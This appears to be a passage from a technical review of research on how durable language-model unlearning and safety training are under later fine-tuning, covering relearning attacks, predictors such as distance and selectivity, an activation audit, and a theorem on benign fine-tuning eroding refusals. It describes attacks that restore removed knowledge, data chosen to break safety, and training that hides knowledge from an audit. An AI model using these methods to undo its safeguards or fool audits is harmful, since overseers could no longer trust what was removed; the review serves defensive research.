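3. Add each recorded change both to the defended model and to the unlearned model, which serves as the reference.
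4. Adjust e, and nothing else, to lower the loss below.

$$L(e)=\frac13\sum_{k}\Big[F(\theta_1+e+d_k)+\lambda\,D(\theta_1+d_k,\ \theta_1+e+d_k)\Big]$$

F is the forget loss of the original unlearning method, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions on retained text. Both models have to receive the same recorded change. If the developer fine-tuned them separately, they would follow different paths, and the loss would penalise the defence for the difference. D covers only retained text, so it doesn't protect removed answers that the reference model has relearned.

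After updating e 100 times, the developer fine-tunes each of the last five saved versions for ten steps on AGNews, a set of news stories, and keeps one that learns well. The released weights include this version of e.

### Which averages the headline figures use

Li and colleagues tested UMU on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. They used TOFU and FaithUn, a benchmark of facts about real people that models learned in their original training. The starting methods were gradient difference, RMU, NPO and KLUE, which restricts unlearning to the neurons that contribute most to the unwanted facts. In the relearning attacks, they trained the models on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tested them on the rest.

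The abstract reports an average reduction in relearning of 30.4 points "across all four base unlearning methods", but elsewhere the paper reports 28.8 points. Recalculating the averages from the paper's main table shows where both figures come from.

| Average reduction, in points | 10% attack | 30% attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, RMU and KLUE | 28.8 | 32.0 | 30.4 |
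| The same three and NPO | 22.5 | 24.6 | 23.5 |

Both figures leave out NPO, so the abstract's description is wrong. NPO already resisted these attacks well, so it had little room to improve. NPO's TOFU results also need checking. All 12 of its forgetting and recovery scores, alone or combined with UMU or sharpness-aware training, are exactly 0.68 points higher for Qwen than for Llama, which is very unlikely if the two models were run separately.

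UMU still lowers scores under attack by a large amount. TOFU scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and mismatched answers score about 20. On Llama, the 10% attack raised the score for gradient difference to 45.4 without UMU and 25.0 with it, so UMU prevented most of the recovery. The score for RMU rose to 88.0 without UMU and 52.3 with it, a big improvement, but much of the knowledge was still recoverable.

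The average reduction of 9.9 points after benign fine-tuning on 1,000 general instructions is weaker evidence. The average again excludes NPO, and most of the reduction comes from FaithUn, where guessing scores about 33%. None of the models without UMU scored clearly above 33% there after benign fine-tuning, so there was no clear recovery for UMU to prevent. On TOFU, these models scored between 20 and 23, which is also close to the score for mismatched answers.

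### Separating resistance from lost plasticity

To tell resistance from lost plasticity, a tester has to fine-tune the released model on a new task and compare its accuracy on that task with an undefended model's. Li and colleagues did this for versions of UMU with and without its two main parts. The table shows the results for gradient difference on TOFU with Llama.

| Version | Score after 10% attack | Accuracy on AGNews |
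|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference alone | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| Old reference, last version kept | 25.6 | 76.2% |
| Old reference, best learner kept | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| Matched reference, last version kept | 24.5 | 82.4% |
| Matched reference, best learner kept | 25.0 | 85.2% |

All four defended models resisted relearning about equally well, but with the old reference they learned the news task less well than the undefended model. The matched reference added 5.1 to 6.3 points for both models on both benchmarks.

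Without selection, the matched reference does little more than restore the accuracy that the defence would otherwise have reduced. Most of the gain over gradient difference comes from choosing the version that learns best, and Li and colleagues made that choice on AGNews too. Selecting on AGNews doesn't seem to have distorted the result much. For the three methods in the headline averages, UMU raised AGNews accuracy by 3.5 points. It also raised accuracy on three tasks that weren't used for selection, by 2.4 points on film reviews, 3.6 on duplicate questions and 3.3 on school mathematics.

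The two versions differed most clearly when λ, the weight on the retention loss, was raised from 1 to 3. The score after the 10% attack fell to 9.7 with the old reference and 11.3 with the matched one, but accuracy on AGNews was 74.4% with the old reference and 84.6% with the matched one. Lowering λ to 0.1 left both versions almost as vulnerable as gradient difference alone. This is odd, because the forget loss on the attacked model is the part that should prevent relearning, and its weight stayed the same. Li and colleagues don't explain why the protection depends so much on a loss computed on retained text.

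The old-reference version also differs from TAR and AntiDote, which both compare models before the update. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of reference matters when models are compared after the update. It doesn't show that TAR loses plasticity, and the main results don't include TAR or MUDMAN.

Tracking both measures through a single run makes the test stricter, because a model that learns slowly may not have had time to recover the removed facts. The old-reference version was the defended model mentioned earlier, which regained almost none of those facts when fine-tuned on AGNews but also learned the news task poorly. In the same test, the UMU model regained 0.9 points, less than a third as much as the model trained with gradient difference alone, and learned the news task best.

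That test lasted only one pass through the data, so it can't show whether the old-reference version had lost the ability to learn or was only learning more slowly. If it was slower, a higher learning rate or a longer run might restore both the missing accuracy on the news task and the removed facts. Li and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of passes in their relearning attacks, and doing the same for the new task would show which explanation is correct.

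## Distance, flatness and selectivity as predictors of durability

Simulating later training during unlearning takes a lot of compute, so several groups have looked for a simpler property that makes unlearning last. The candidates are how far unlearning moved the weights, which weights it moved, how flat the forget loss is around the unlearned model, and how much of the knowledge is still readable inside the model. Some of these properties involve an angle between u and d, though none is itself such an angle.

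### Recovery from retained data alone

The evidence that distance predicts durability comes from small image classifiers, which take little enough compute to retrain from scratch as a control. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, trained a network with about 11 million weights on CIFAR-10 and made it unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They chose atypical pictures because a network can recognize a typical aeroplane it has never seen, so a correct answer on a typical picture wouldn't show that unlearned knowledge had returned.

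After unlearning with several standard methods, the networks classified about half of the forgotten pictures correctly, much like a network retrained without them. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on only the retained pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for the weakest methods but stayed at about 50% for the retrained network, so information about those pictures must have survived unlearning.

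Fine-tuning on new pictures of the same kind restored somewhat less than fine-tuning on the retained ones. This fits Hinton and Plaut's explanation of relearning, since only the retained pictures had shaped the original weights. A standard privacy test, which uses a network's outputs to infer whether a picture was in the training data, did not reveal the vulnerability. For SCRUB, one of the vulnerable methods, the test was right 51.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

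### Distance from the original model

Siddiqui and colleagues found that networks recovered more when unlearning had moved their weights less. They measured this movement by *L2 distance*, the length ‖u‖ of the unlearning update. SCRUB and random relabelling, which trains the network on random labels for the forget set, produced short updates, and the networks recovered almost completely. Methods that also shrink the weights produced longer updates, and the networks recovered less.

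Their second measure, *linear mode connectivity*, follows the straight line between the two models:

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

A dip in accuracy partway along the line between two models is called a barrier. There was a barrier between the original network and the one retrained from scratch, but not between the original and the SCRUB network. A barrier could matter because the earlier proof that relearning the forget set must oppose u assumes the error is convex along this line.

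Siddiqui and colleagues then built three methods to increase the separation:

- *Weight Distortion* adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on retained data.
- *Weight Dist Reg* trains on retained data while rewarding distance from the original weights.
- *Connectivity-based fine-tuning* creates a barrier by raising the loss at the midpoint of the line.

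A single pass of unlearning with Weight Distortion reduced accuracy on the forgotten pictures to 43.5%, and fine-tuning on retained data raised it only to 61.1%. But after fine-tuning, the network scored about 90% on new pictures, compared with about 94% for networks that had barely unlearned anything. In general, the methods that resisted relearning best had the lowest accuracy. TAR added no protection in these networks. Weight Dist Reg also became vulnerable when the researchers used the same settings on a network twice the size.

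Connectivity-based fine-tuning created the largest barrier but a fairly small distance, and it protected less than the other two methods on CIFAR-10. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance is the more reliable predictor of durability.

These experiments changed direction as well as distance. In a network with 11 million weights, noise of this size has a length of about 66, and a random direction is almost orthogonal to any given later update. The fine-tuning that follows the noise then removes much of the change that training on retained data would reverse, leaving the part that such training doesn't affect. Much of Weight Distortion's durability may therefore come from the direction of its update.

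### What extra distance can buy

The quadratic model gives distance a role, though a small one. Suppose the knowledge stays suppressed as long as the displacement along some direction is at least c. If unlearning moves the model a distance s along it and the later task has curvature λ there, the knowledge returns at

$$t=\frac{\ln(s/c)}{\lambda}.$$

With s = 10c and λ = 10, this happens at t = 0.23. Doubling the distance delays it to 0.30, while halving the curvature delays it to 0.46. Extra distance therefore delays it somewhat, but usually less than a flatter direction does.

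Distance matters more if one asks how much error the model makes over the whole course of relearning. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose this as a measure of unlearning. Their *relearning convergence delay* adds up the error on the forget set, above its minimum, for as long as the model trains on that set. In the quadratic model, a displacement s along a direction with curvature λ contributes

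$$\int_0^\infty \tfrac12\lambda s^2e^{-2\lambda t}\,dt=\frac{s^2}{4}.$$

If the original model was at the minimum and every direction has some curvature, the curvature cancels out and the total error over time is ‖u‖²/4, which depends only on distance. A displacement of 1 adds an error of 5 in a direction with curvature 10. In a direction with curvature 0.1, it adds an error of 0.05 that lasts 100 times as long. Both contribute ¼ to the total, but an error of 0.05 may be too small to suppress any knowledge.

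Tran and Woo's unlearning method mixes fresh random weights into the model at every step, usually along with gradient ascent on the forget set. They justify the random weights with an upper bound on the delay, which grows with the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Raising an upper bound permits a longer delay but doesn't guarantee one. In image classifiers, the method produced long delays and accuracy close to that of a retrained model. In the image generator Stable Diffusion, adding both parts of the method shortened the delay, from 538 to 517 with one base method and from 530 to 507 with another. Tran and Woo attribute the reversal to the Adam optimizer. The delay measures durability directly but can't predict it, because calculating the delay requires relearning the forget set.

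### Which weights moved

A model's weights can move a long way without the model forgetting much. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) added random noise to Qwen2.5, a language model with 14 billion weights, which moved its weights a distance of 404. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions barely changed, from 58.3% to 56.2%, and fell slightly further after training on retained data. The model had almost nothing to recover, yet it looks durable if judged by distance or by how little its accuracy rose during fine-tuning.

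Chen and colleagues propose that what matters is whether unlearning changed weights that the forget set uses and retained data doesn't. Take a weight W_ij that multiplies input j of a layer, and let a_j and b_j be the typical size of that input on forget-set and retained text. The importance of the weight to each kind of text is

$$P_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{a_j}{b_j},\qquad Q_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{b_j}{a_j}.$$

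(The actual formulas add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) If D contains the squared change in each weight, the *forget–retain alignment gap* (FRAG) is

$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(P,D)-\cos(Q,D).$$

For example, two weights of size 1 might have different inputs. The first weight's input has size 4 on forget-set text and 1 on retained text, and the second's has the reverse. Changing only the first weight gives a FRAG of 0.94, and changing both equally gives zero.

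Training on text where input j is near zero hardly changes W_ij, so an unlearning change to that weight survives. Selectivity is therefore a version of the earlier condition on orthogonal activations that considers one input at a time instead of arbitrary directions. Chen and colleagues note that the argument weakens when an attacker trains on the forget set, which activates those inputs again. Adam also weakens it by enlarging the steps of weights with small gradients.

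### How well selectivity predicts recovery

To test FRAG, Chen and colleagues unlearned TOFU authors from two small Llama models and then fine-tuned them on forget-set and retained data together. They measured *extraction strength*, the share of an answer that the model can reproduce word for word when given the part before it. Across 30 models, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the rise in extraction strength, compared with −0.36 for distance, where −1 would mean a perfect predictor of durability. When models from Chen and colleagues' own pruning method were excluded, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

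The published correlation for FRAG is hard to reconcile with the paper's detailed results. Recalculating the correlations from those results, excluding the group's own method, reproduces the published −0.10 for distance but gives only about −0.3 for FRAG. Rounding in the listed scores can't explain the difference. Among the 18 models whose unlearning method changed weights densely, FRAG's correlation is close to zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG separates selective updates from dense ones much better than it ranks the dense ones.

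Better evidence for selectivity comes from their pruning method, *Forget-Retain Pruning* (FRP). It ranks the weights in each row of a matrix, favouring large weights that matter more to the forget set and less to retained data, and sets the top few percent to zero. The table compares FRP with an earlier method, selective pruning, at nearly equal distances on the smaller Llama model.

| Method and share of weights removed | Distance | Extraction strength before relearning | Rise during relearning | General utility |
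|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective pruning, 2.5% | 86.3 | 0.274 | 0.173 | 0.539 |
| FRP, 1.5% | 89.1 | 0.090 | 0.079 | 0.483 |
| Selective pruning, 5% | 120.1 | 0.131 | 0.144 | 0.499 |
| FRP, 4% | 122.8 | 0.054 | 0.049 | 0.366 |

At the same distance, FRP models forgot more and recovered less, so distance can't explain FRP's advantage. They were also less capable, which might account for some of the difference. But in a separate comparison at matched utility, extraction strength rose 1.9 to 4.9 times as much with RMU as with FRP.

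On Qwen2.5, FRP lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 58.3% to 42.9%, and training on retained data didn't raise it again. But 42.9% is still well above chance, and the MMLU score also fell from 78.8% to 66.8%, a large drop in absolute terms. When a model is trained on forget-set and retained data together, FRP only slows recovery. After ten passes on the smaller Llama model, extraction strength had reached 0.75, compared with 0.37 for a model that had never learned the authors.

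Chen and colleagues also tried linear mode connectivity on language models. The barrier was exactly zero for all 42 models unlearned with FRP or dense methods, so it couldn't distinguish durable models from fragile ones.

### Flatness around the unlearned model

Flatness has come up before as a property of the later task: an unlearning update lasts if the later task's loss is flat along it. *Sharpness-aware unlearning* instead makes the *forget loss* flat around the unlearned model, so that small changes in any direction do little to bring the knowledge back. Chongyu Fan, Jinghan Jia and colleagues proposed it in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025), adapting sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique for training models that perform well on new data. The objective is

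$$\min_\theta\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}F(\theta+\delta)+\gamma R(\theta)\Big],$$

where δ is the most damaging weight change of length at most ρ. To first order, that change points straight up the forget gradient:

$$\delta=\rho\,\frac{\nabla F}{\lVert\nabla F\rVert},\qquad F(\theta+\delta)\approx F(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla F\rVert.$$

Each training step therefore works as follows:

1. Compute the forget gradient at the current weights.
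2. Move the weights temporarily by a distance ρ along it, which brings the knowledge back fastest.
3. Compute the forget gradient again at this worse position.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with this second gradient and the ordinary retain gradient.

When the forget loss is the negative of the model's error, as in gradient ascent, the temporary move is in the same direction as an attacker's first training step on the forget set. The method is then a one-step version of training against simulated attacks.

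The second gradient differs from the first by roughly ρ∇²F times the unit vector along ∇F, so the update depends on the curvature of F. Near a minimum of F, the gradient points mostly along the sharpest directions. If the model is 0.1 away from the minimum along each of two directions, with curvatures 10 and 0.1, the gradient is (1, 0.01). The temporary move is then almost entirely along the sharp direction, so the update mainly flattens that one.

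This kind of flatness strengthens the gradient condition. For any later update d no longer than ρ, the slope term ∇F·d is at most ρ‖∇F‖, so shrinking the gradient limits what every short update can do, and the developer doesn't have to guess the later task. But the method also shrinks the gradient in directions that later tasks may never use, and it gives no guarantee once fine-tuning has moved the model further than ρ.

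Its best results are against relearning attacks. In the 60-sample attack by Wang and colleagues, forget quality fell less with it than with ILU:

| Base method | With sharpness-aware unlearning | With ILU |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| RMU | 0.06 | 0.14 |

This attack suits sharpness-aware unlearning, which prepares for steps along the forget gradient, while ILU's penalty uses mathematics problems.

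Xiao and colleagues found less consistent gains. Sharpness-aware training beat MCU on the cybersecurity questions when added to MLP Breaking with CIR, but it didn't help as reliably in other combinations.

One possible reason is that sharpness-aware training, which ordinarily keeps a model from memorizing noise, loses this property when fitting the forget set, as *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* shows. How well the model generalizes then depends on the strength of the signal in the data. In that paper's experiments, sharpness-aware training still outperformed ordinary gradient descent and needed less signal from retained data.

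### Knowledge that is still readable inside the model

Distance, selectivity and flatness describe the weights or the loss around them. A model can also be durable because little knowledge is left to recover. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, look for what is left with an audit called *J-Access*, which requires no further training of the unlearned model:

1. Ask the model questions that point to a forgotten TOFU author without giving the name, and keep those where it doesn't answer with the name.
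2. Record the activations in the middle and later layers.
3. Multiply them by a matrix of average derivatives, the Jacobian, which estimates how the remaining layers would transform them.
4. Convert the result into scores for possible next tokens, and check whether part of the author's name is among the top ten.

If A is the share of questions where this happens, the score is

$$\text{J-Access}=\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

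A score of 1 means the name is as accessible as in the original model, and 0 means it is as accessible as in a model that never learned about the author. If the rates were 60% for the original model, 10% for the retrained one and 45% for the unlearned one, the score would be 0.7.

Song and colleagues audited 398 public models that other researchers had produced with eight unlearning methods. In 85% of them, the names were more accessible than in the retrained model, and the median score was 0.69. Song's team then fine-tuned a sample of the models on some of the forgotten authors, tested them on the others, and subtracted the retrained model's gain from the same training.

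Models with higher scores recovered more facts (rank correlation 0.35) and needed fewer training steps to recover (−0.70). Among models unlearned with the same method, the correlation with the number of recovered facts was 0.45, rising to 0.71 when the audit included words from the answers as well as names. The correlation was only 0.18 among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, the models where a developer would most want a warning.

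The audit couldn't predict which facts would return. Given one fact that later returned and one that didn't, it ranked the returning fact higher 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts, so a little fine-tuning reopens it for all of them. This is close to the repair explanation, and it would account for why a model's overall score is informative when the scores of single facts are not.

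When the researchers penalized models for high J-Access scores during training, increasing the penalty lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.55 but raised the share of facts that returned after fine-tuning from 28% to 39%. The training had hidden the knowledge from the audit. J-Access therefore complements orthogonality as a check on whether there is anything left to protect, but it can't replace orthogonality as a training objective.

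### Separating length from direction

J-Access is the only predictor here whose correlation held up until researchers intervened on it, which shows why correlation isn't enough. FRAG has so far been tested only by correlation. FRP follows the same principle but doesn't optimize the FRAG score, so it doesn't test the score directly. For distance, barriers and flatness, researchers have built models with more of the property and measured how much those models recovered. But these interventions also changed other things. Weight Distortion altered the direction of the update as well as its length, and sharpness-aware unlearning altered the whole path of training.

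Chen and colleagues' comparison at equal distances comes closest to separating the effect of length from that of placement. But they don't measure u·d, so the comparison can't show whether FRP's updates lasted because later training moved at right angles to them.

A more direct experiment would take one unlearned model and double the length of its update, ‖u‖, by adding random movement along directions that affect predictions on neither the forget set nor retained text. If the longer version recovered the forgotten knowledge more slowly under the same fine-tuning, distance itself would protect the unlearning. If the orthogonality account is right, the two versions should recover equally fast.

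The reverse test would keep the length of the unlearning update fixed and vary its direction. It needs two unlearned models that have forgotten equally much and perform equally well on other tasks, but whose unlearning updates overlap to different degrees with the update from a trial fine-tuning run. Fine-tuning both models on the task used in the trial would show whether the overlap determines how much knowledge returns. Fine-tuning both on a second, unrelated task would show whether any advantage carries over to updates the developer didn't measure.

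## Whether orthogonality lasts as training continues

An unlearning update that overlaps little with a short trial run may overlap more with a long one, because the direction of training changes over time. Springer and colleagues object to orthogonality on this basis, arguing that fine-tuning can start at right angles to the directions a behaviour depends on and later curve into them, and that this is why harmless fine-tuning weakens safety training. Their paper is about refusals and similar behaviour, but unlearning might fail in the same way.

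### How a path curves

Take a model with two weights, x and y, both starting at 0. Suppose a customer fine-tunes it on the loss x + cxy, and moving y away from 0 damages its safety training by ½λy². The gradient of the fine-tuning loss is (1 + cy, cx), which is (1, 0) at the start, so the first step changes only x and does no damage. But once x has moved, the second entry is no longer zero. Under gradient flow,

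$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-(1+cy),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-cx.$$

Early on x ≈ −t, so y grows at a rate of about ct, which gives

$$y\approx\tfrac12ct^2,\qquad \text{damage}\approx\tfrac18\lambda c^2t^4.$$

Early in training, doubling the training time multiplies y by about 4 and the damage by about 16. (With c = 1 the exact solution is y = cosh t − 1, and going from t = 0.1 to t = 0.2 multiplies the damage by 16.1.) A developer who checked only the first gradient would conclude that this fine-tuning was safe.

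The constant c is a mixed second derivative of the fine-tuning loss. It measures how much the slope along y changes as x changes, and if c is zero, the path stays straight.

### The alignment instability condition

For a real model, let g be the fine-tuning gradient and H the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, both at the aligned model. Let 𝓘 be the Fisher information matrix for the safety behaviour, so that a small weight change v does damage of about ½vᵀ𝓘v. Springer and colleagues say that a model meets the *alignment instability condition* if three things hold:

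1. *Low-rank sensitivity.* A few eigenvalues of 𝓘 are all at least λ, and the rest add up to no more than a small number ε. P is the projection onto the eigenvectors of the large ones, which are the sensitive directions.
2. *Initial orthogonality.* The gradient has almost no component in those directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. *Curvature coupling.* The gradient turns towards them as training proceeds, so ‖𝓘^(1/2)PHg‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

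The vector Hg describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along the gradient. In the small example, Hg is (0, c) and γ is c√λ.

The proof expands the training path to second order:

$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)=-tg+\tfrac12t^2Hg+O(t^3).$$

Since the first term has almost no sensitive component, the second takes over, and the movement into the sensitive directions satisfies

$$\big\lVert \mathcal I^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta(0))\big\rVert\ \ge\ \tfrac12\gamma t^2-\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon t-O(t^3),$$

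where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of 𝓘. Drift therefore grows with the square of the training time. Damage is half the square of the left-hand side, so it grows with the fourth power, as about γ²t⁴/8. (The published corollary has λγ²t⁴, which counts λ twice because γ already includes it. The proof itself ends with γ²t⁴.)

If the gradient has a sizeable component in the sensitive directions from the start, drift occurs even without curvature. The drift then grows in proportion to t and the damage in proportion to t², which is faster at first than when curvature causes the drift.

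### What the theorem doesn't establish

Springer and colleagues' result is conditional and covers only early training, although they call the damage "structurally inevitable". A real fine-tuning loss has a minimum, where the drift stops. If the customer's loss is x + x² + xy + y², the first step again changes only x, and y again grows as t²/2 at first. Doubling the training time from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the damage by about 12, but doubling it from 1 to 2 multiplies it by less than 3. Training converges to y = 1/3, where the damage is λ/18. In a long run, the damage depends more on where the task's minimum lies than on the angle of the first step.

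The sensitive directions can also move. Suppose the damage is ½λ(y − kx²)², so that the safe region is a curved valley instead of a straight one. At the starting point its curvature is the same as before, and all three conditions still hold. But on the original path, with x ≈ −t and y ≈ ct²/2, the damage is now

$$\tfrac12\lambda\Big(\frac c2-k\Big)^2t^4.$$

If k = c/2, the valley bends with the path and the fourth-power damage disappears. If k is negative, the damage is worse than before.

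According to the paper's main text, such rotation adds only "constant-factor and lower-order corrections". But the appendix subtracts a rotation term ρt², which grows as fast as the drift itself, and requires γ to exceed ρ, when its inequality would require γ to exceed 2ρ. The proof of the fourth-power law also leaves an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so the bound as written doesn't guarantee any damage early in training. The theorem doesn't show that the mechanism is unavoidable, although the small example shows that it is possible.

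The theorem also assumes plain gradient flow, whereas most fine-tuning uses Adam. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats Adam's first step as the negative sign of each gradient entry. This step can have a component along the sensitive direction even when the gradient doesn't. For example, the gradient (2, 1) is orthogonal to the sensitive direction (1, −2), but the signs of its entries, (1, 1), have an inner product of −1 with that direction.

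### The experiments on Qwen and Llama

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Each model then answered 520 harmful requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
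| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 GSM8K mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca instructions chosen to break safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

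Full fine-tuning increased harmfulness in every case. Contrary to the paper's claim that all fine-tuning did so, Llama's harmfulness scores didn't rise when it was trained on summarization or mathematics with LoRA.

To see whether geometry explains these scores, the team computed an *overlap score* for each fine-tuned model. This is vᵀ𝓘v, where v is a compressed version of the weight change. After full fine-tuning, the overlap score was much higher for the advice datasets and the openly harmful one than for the benign ones. The specially chosen Alpaca instructions were an exception, because they did a lot of harm but their overlap score wasn't clearly different from those of the benign data. Mathematics problems also made Qwen nearly as harmful as the bad advice did, even though their overlap was low.

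With LoRA, the overlap score was only weakly related to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest this is either because LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which makes overlap with the original Fisher matrix predict harmfulness less reliably, or because curvature coupling matters more when updates are restricted.

The experiments can't distinguish between these because the team didn't compute Hg, the term on which the argument depends. They call computing it prohibitive, but Hg is a Hessian multiplied by a single vector, and McKinney and colleagues point out that such products are efficient to compute on small batches, even when the full Hessian is too large to store. Hg can also be approximated from just two gradients, one taken before a small step and one after.

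The overlap score is calculated from the final weight change, so it can't show whether overlap was present from the start or developed later. The team also didn't track damage during training, so the fourth-power law is untested. If the law holds, a log-log plot of early damage against training time should have a slope of 4.

Their evidence for the first condition is also incomplete. They estimated each Fisher matrix from the gradients of 100 safe answers, so it could have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, make a more useful comparison between safety data and science questions. On average, the largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the sum of the top 64 on safety data and 27% on science questions. Safety does seem to be more concentrated, but that doesn't make it separable. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*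 disputes that safety has a linear subspace of its own. If safety shares directions with useful learning, protecting those directions will limit how well the model learns the new task.

### Signs of drift in real training

Guo and colleagues also tested whether low overlap at the start protects a model. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of openly harmful data. The models then complied with 53–55% of harmful requests, compared with 63–83% after training on 100 random examples. Another way of choosing the examples gave 62–71%. Avoiding initial overlap usually helped, but the models still complied with more than half of the harmful requests. Springer and colleagues would expect this, although the least similar gradients aren't necessarily orthogonal, so some direct overlap may have remained.

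The same group found that sensitivity changes during training. After 100 harmless examples, the largest Fisher eigenvalue for safety had risen 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer, while it continued to fall in the middle layers. For science questions, the rise in the final layer was only 1.2-fold. So sensitive directions measured before fine-tuning can soon be out of date.

Some of that rise may result from the lost refusals rather than cause them. A model that is nearly certain to refuse has almost no gradient on a refusal. For a single token, the squared gradient is roughly proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct token. A fall in p from 99% to 90% would therefore raise the squared gradient about 100-fold, even if nothing else about the geometry changed.

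*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives evidence that the training path does not keep bending. Its measurements of the first Adam step predicted later movement towards misaligned answers, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80, and the slope of this relationship was almost the same at step 20 as at step 375. The slope should have changed if curvature had kept turning the path, though the path could still have turned within the first 20 steps. In line with this, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* assumes that the relative strengths of the coupling between examples stay roughly stable over a short run.

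*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* measures curvature directly in a small-scale study. It trains Pythia-70M on narrow data, then returns it to pretraining data and splits each step's damage to the narrow skill into a slope term and a curvature term. The curvature term matters more when the narrow data was less diluted with pretraining text. However, the study measures the curvature of the loss on the narrow skill, not the curvature of the later task's loss, which bends the training path.

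### Applying the objection to unlearning

The same argument applies to unlearning if the starting point is the unlearned model and the rise in the forget loss takes the place of safety damage. If unlearning has converged and the forget loss has no slope, the calculation is unchanged, and knowledge that the first step of later training does not restore could still return in proportion to the fourth power of training time. If the forget loss still has a slope s along y, it changes by about sct²/2 in the small example. Recovery then grows with the square of training time if s and c have the same sign, but if their signs are opposite, later training at first suppresses the knowledge further.

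This is an inference, since Springer and colleagues ran no unlearning experiments. They also assume that the aligned model already gives exactly the desired distribution of answers, which is a strong assumption for an unlearned model, though an appendix relaxes it. Many unlearned models probably fail for a simpler reason, which is that fine-tuning starts to undo the unlearning immediately. The cosine of −0.41 that Wang and colleagues found between NPO's unlearning update and later fine-tuning is not a case of orthogonality that faded during training.

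The objection is strongest against methods that make only the starting gradients orthogonal. It doesn't apply when the fine-tuning loss is flat along u, as in the earlier limiting case, because every training step is then orthogonal to u. But the loss may not stay flat along u if H changes during training.

Measurements over a whole run include any change in the direction of training during it. ILU's cosine of 0.09 covers the entire later update, and RMU with ILU kept most of its effect until accuracy on the new tasks had levelled off. Those runs at least show that rapid drift back to the removed knowledge isn't inevitable.

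### A direction of reversion

Other work suggests that fine-tuning tends to reverse alignment along a particular direction. The "elasticity" account, which *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes, holds that models rebound towards their pretrained behaviour because pretraining used far more data than alignment did. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes a geometric version in which early training creates a dominant pattern of behaviour, alignment is a shallow displacement from it, and later fine-tuning moves the model's activations back along a direction defined by its training history.

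In the paper's main experiment, the cosine between the change in activations and this direction rose from 0.43 after the first update to 0.65 by step 20, and was still 0.65 at step 100. All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions, which is a weak baseline for real training. The early rise is consistent with a path that turns towards reversion. But the change was already far from orthogonal after one update, so curvature isn't needed to explain much of the reversion.

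When the researchers then blocked movement along the direction during fine-tuning, the final cosine fell from 0.65 to −0.21 and the rate of harmful behaviour fell from 19.0% to 8.5%, while performance on the new task dropped little. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that movement along the direction causes some of the harm. The researchers don't claim that it is the only safety direction.

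Results in weight space suggest the opposite. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) subtracted an unaligned model's weights from an aligned model's and found that changes *orthogonal* to the difference quickly made the model unsafe. This result resembles the earlier two-weight model, where the knowledge returned even though u was intact. The weight-space and activation-space findings are compatible, because a weight change orthogonal to the alignment update can still move the activations back.

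For unlearning, the natural counterpart of the reversion direction is the difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget-set text. The gravitational account includes the return of unlearned capabilities as an example of reversion, but its harmfulness result concerns safety. Blocking movement along the activation difference during ordinary fine-tuning would show whether this also keeps removed knowledge suppressed.

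### Recomputing the protected directions

A developer who controls later training can address the problem Springer and colleagues describe in several ways. The simplest is to remove the protected directions from every step instead of only checking the first. In the small example, deleting the y component at each step keeps y at 0 however strongly the loss curves. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) does something similar. It computes a projection matrix once, from the aligned model's activations on harmful prompts, and applies it to each weight update so that the layer's outputs on those stored activations don't change. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) also keeps its safety subspace fixed, but for guard models, which classify text as harmful or harmless.

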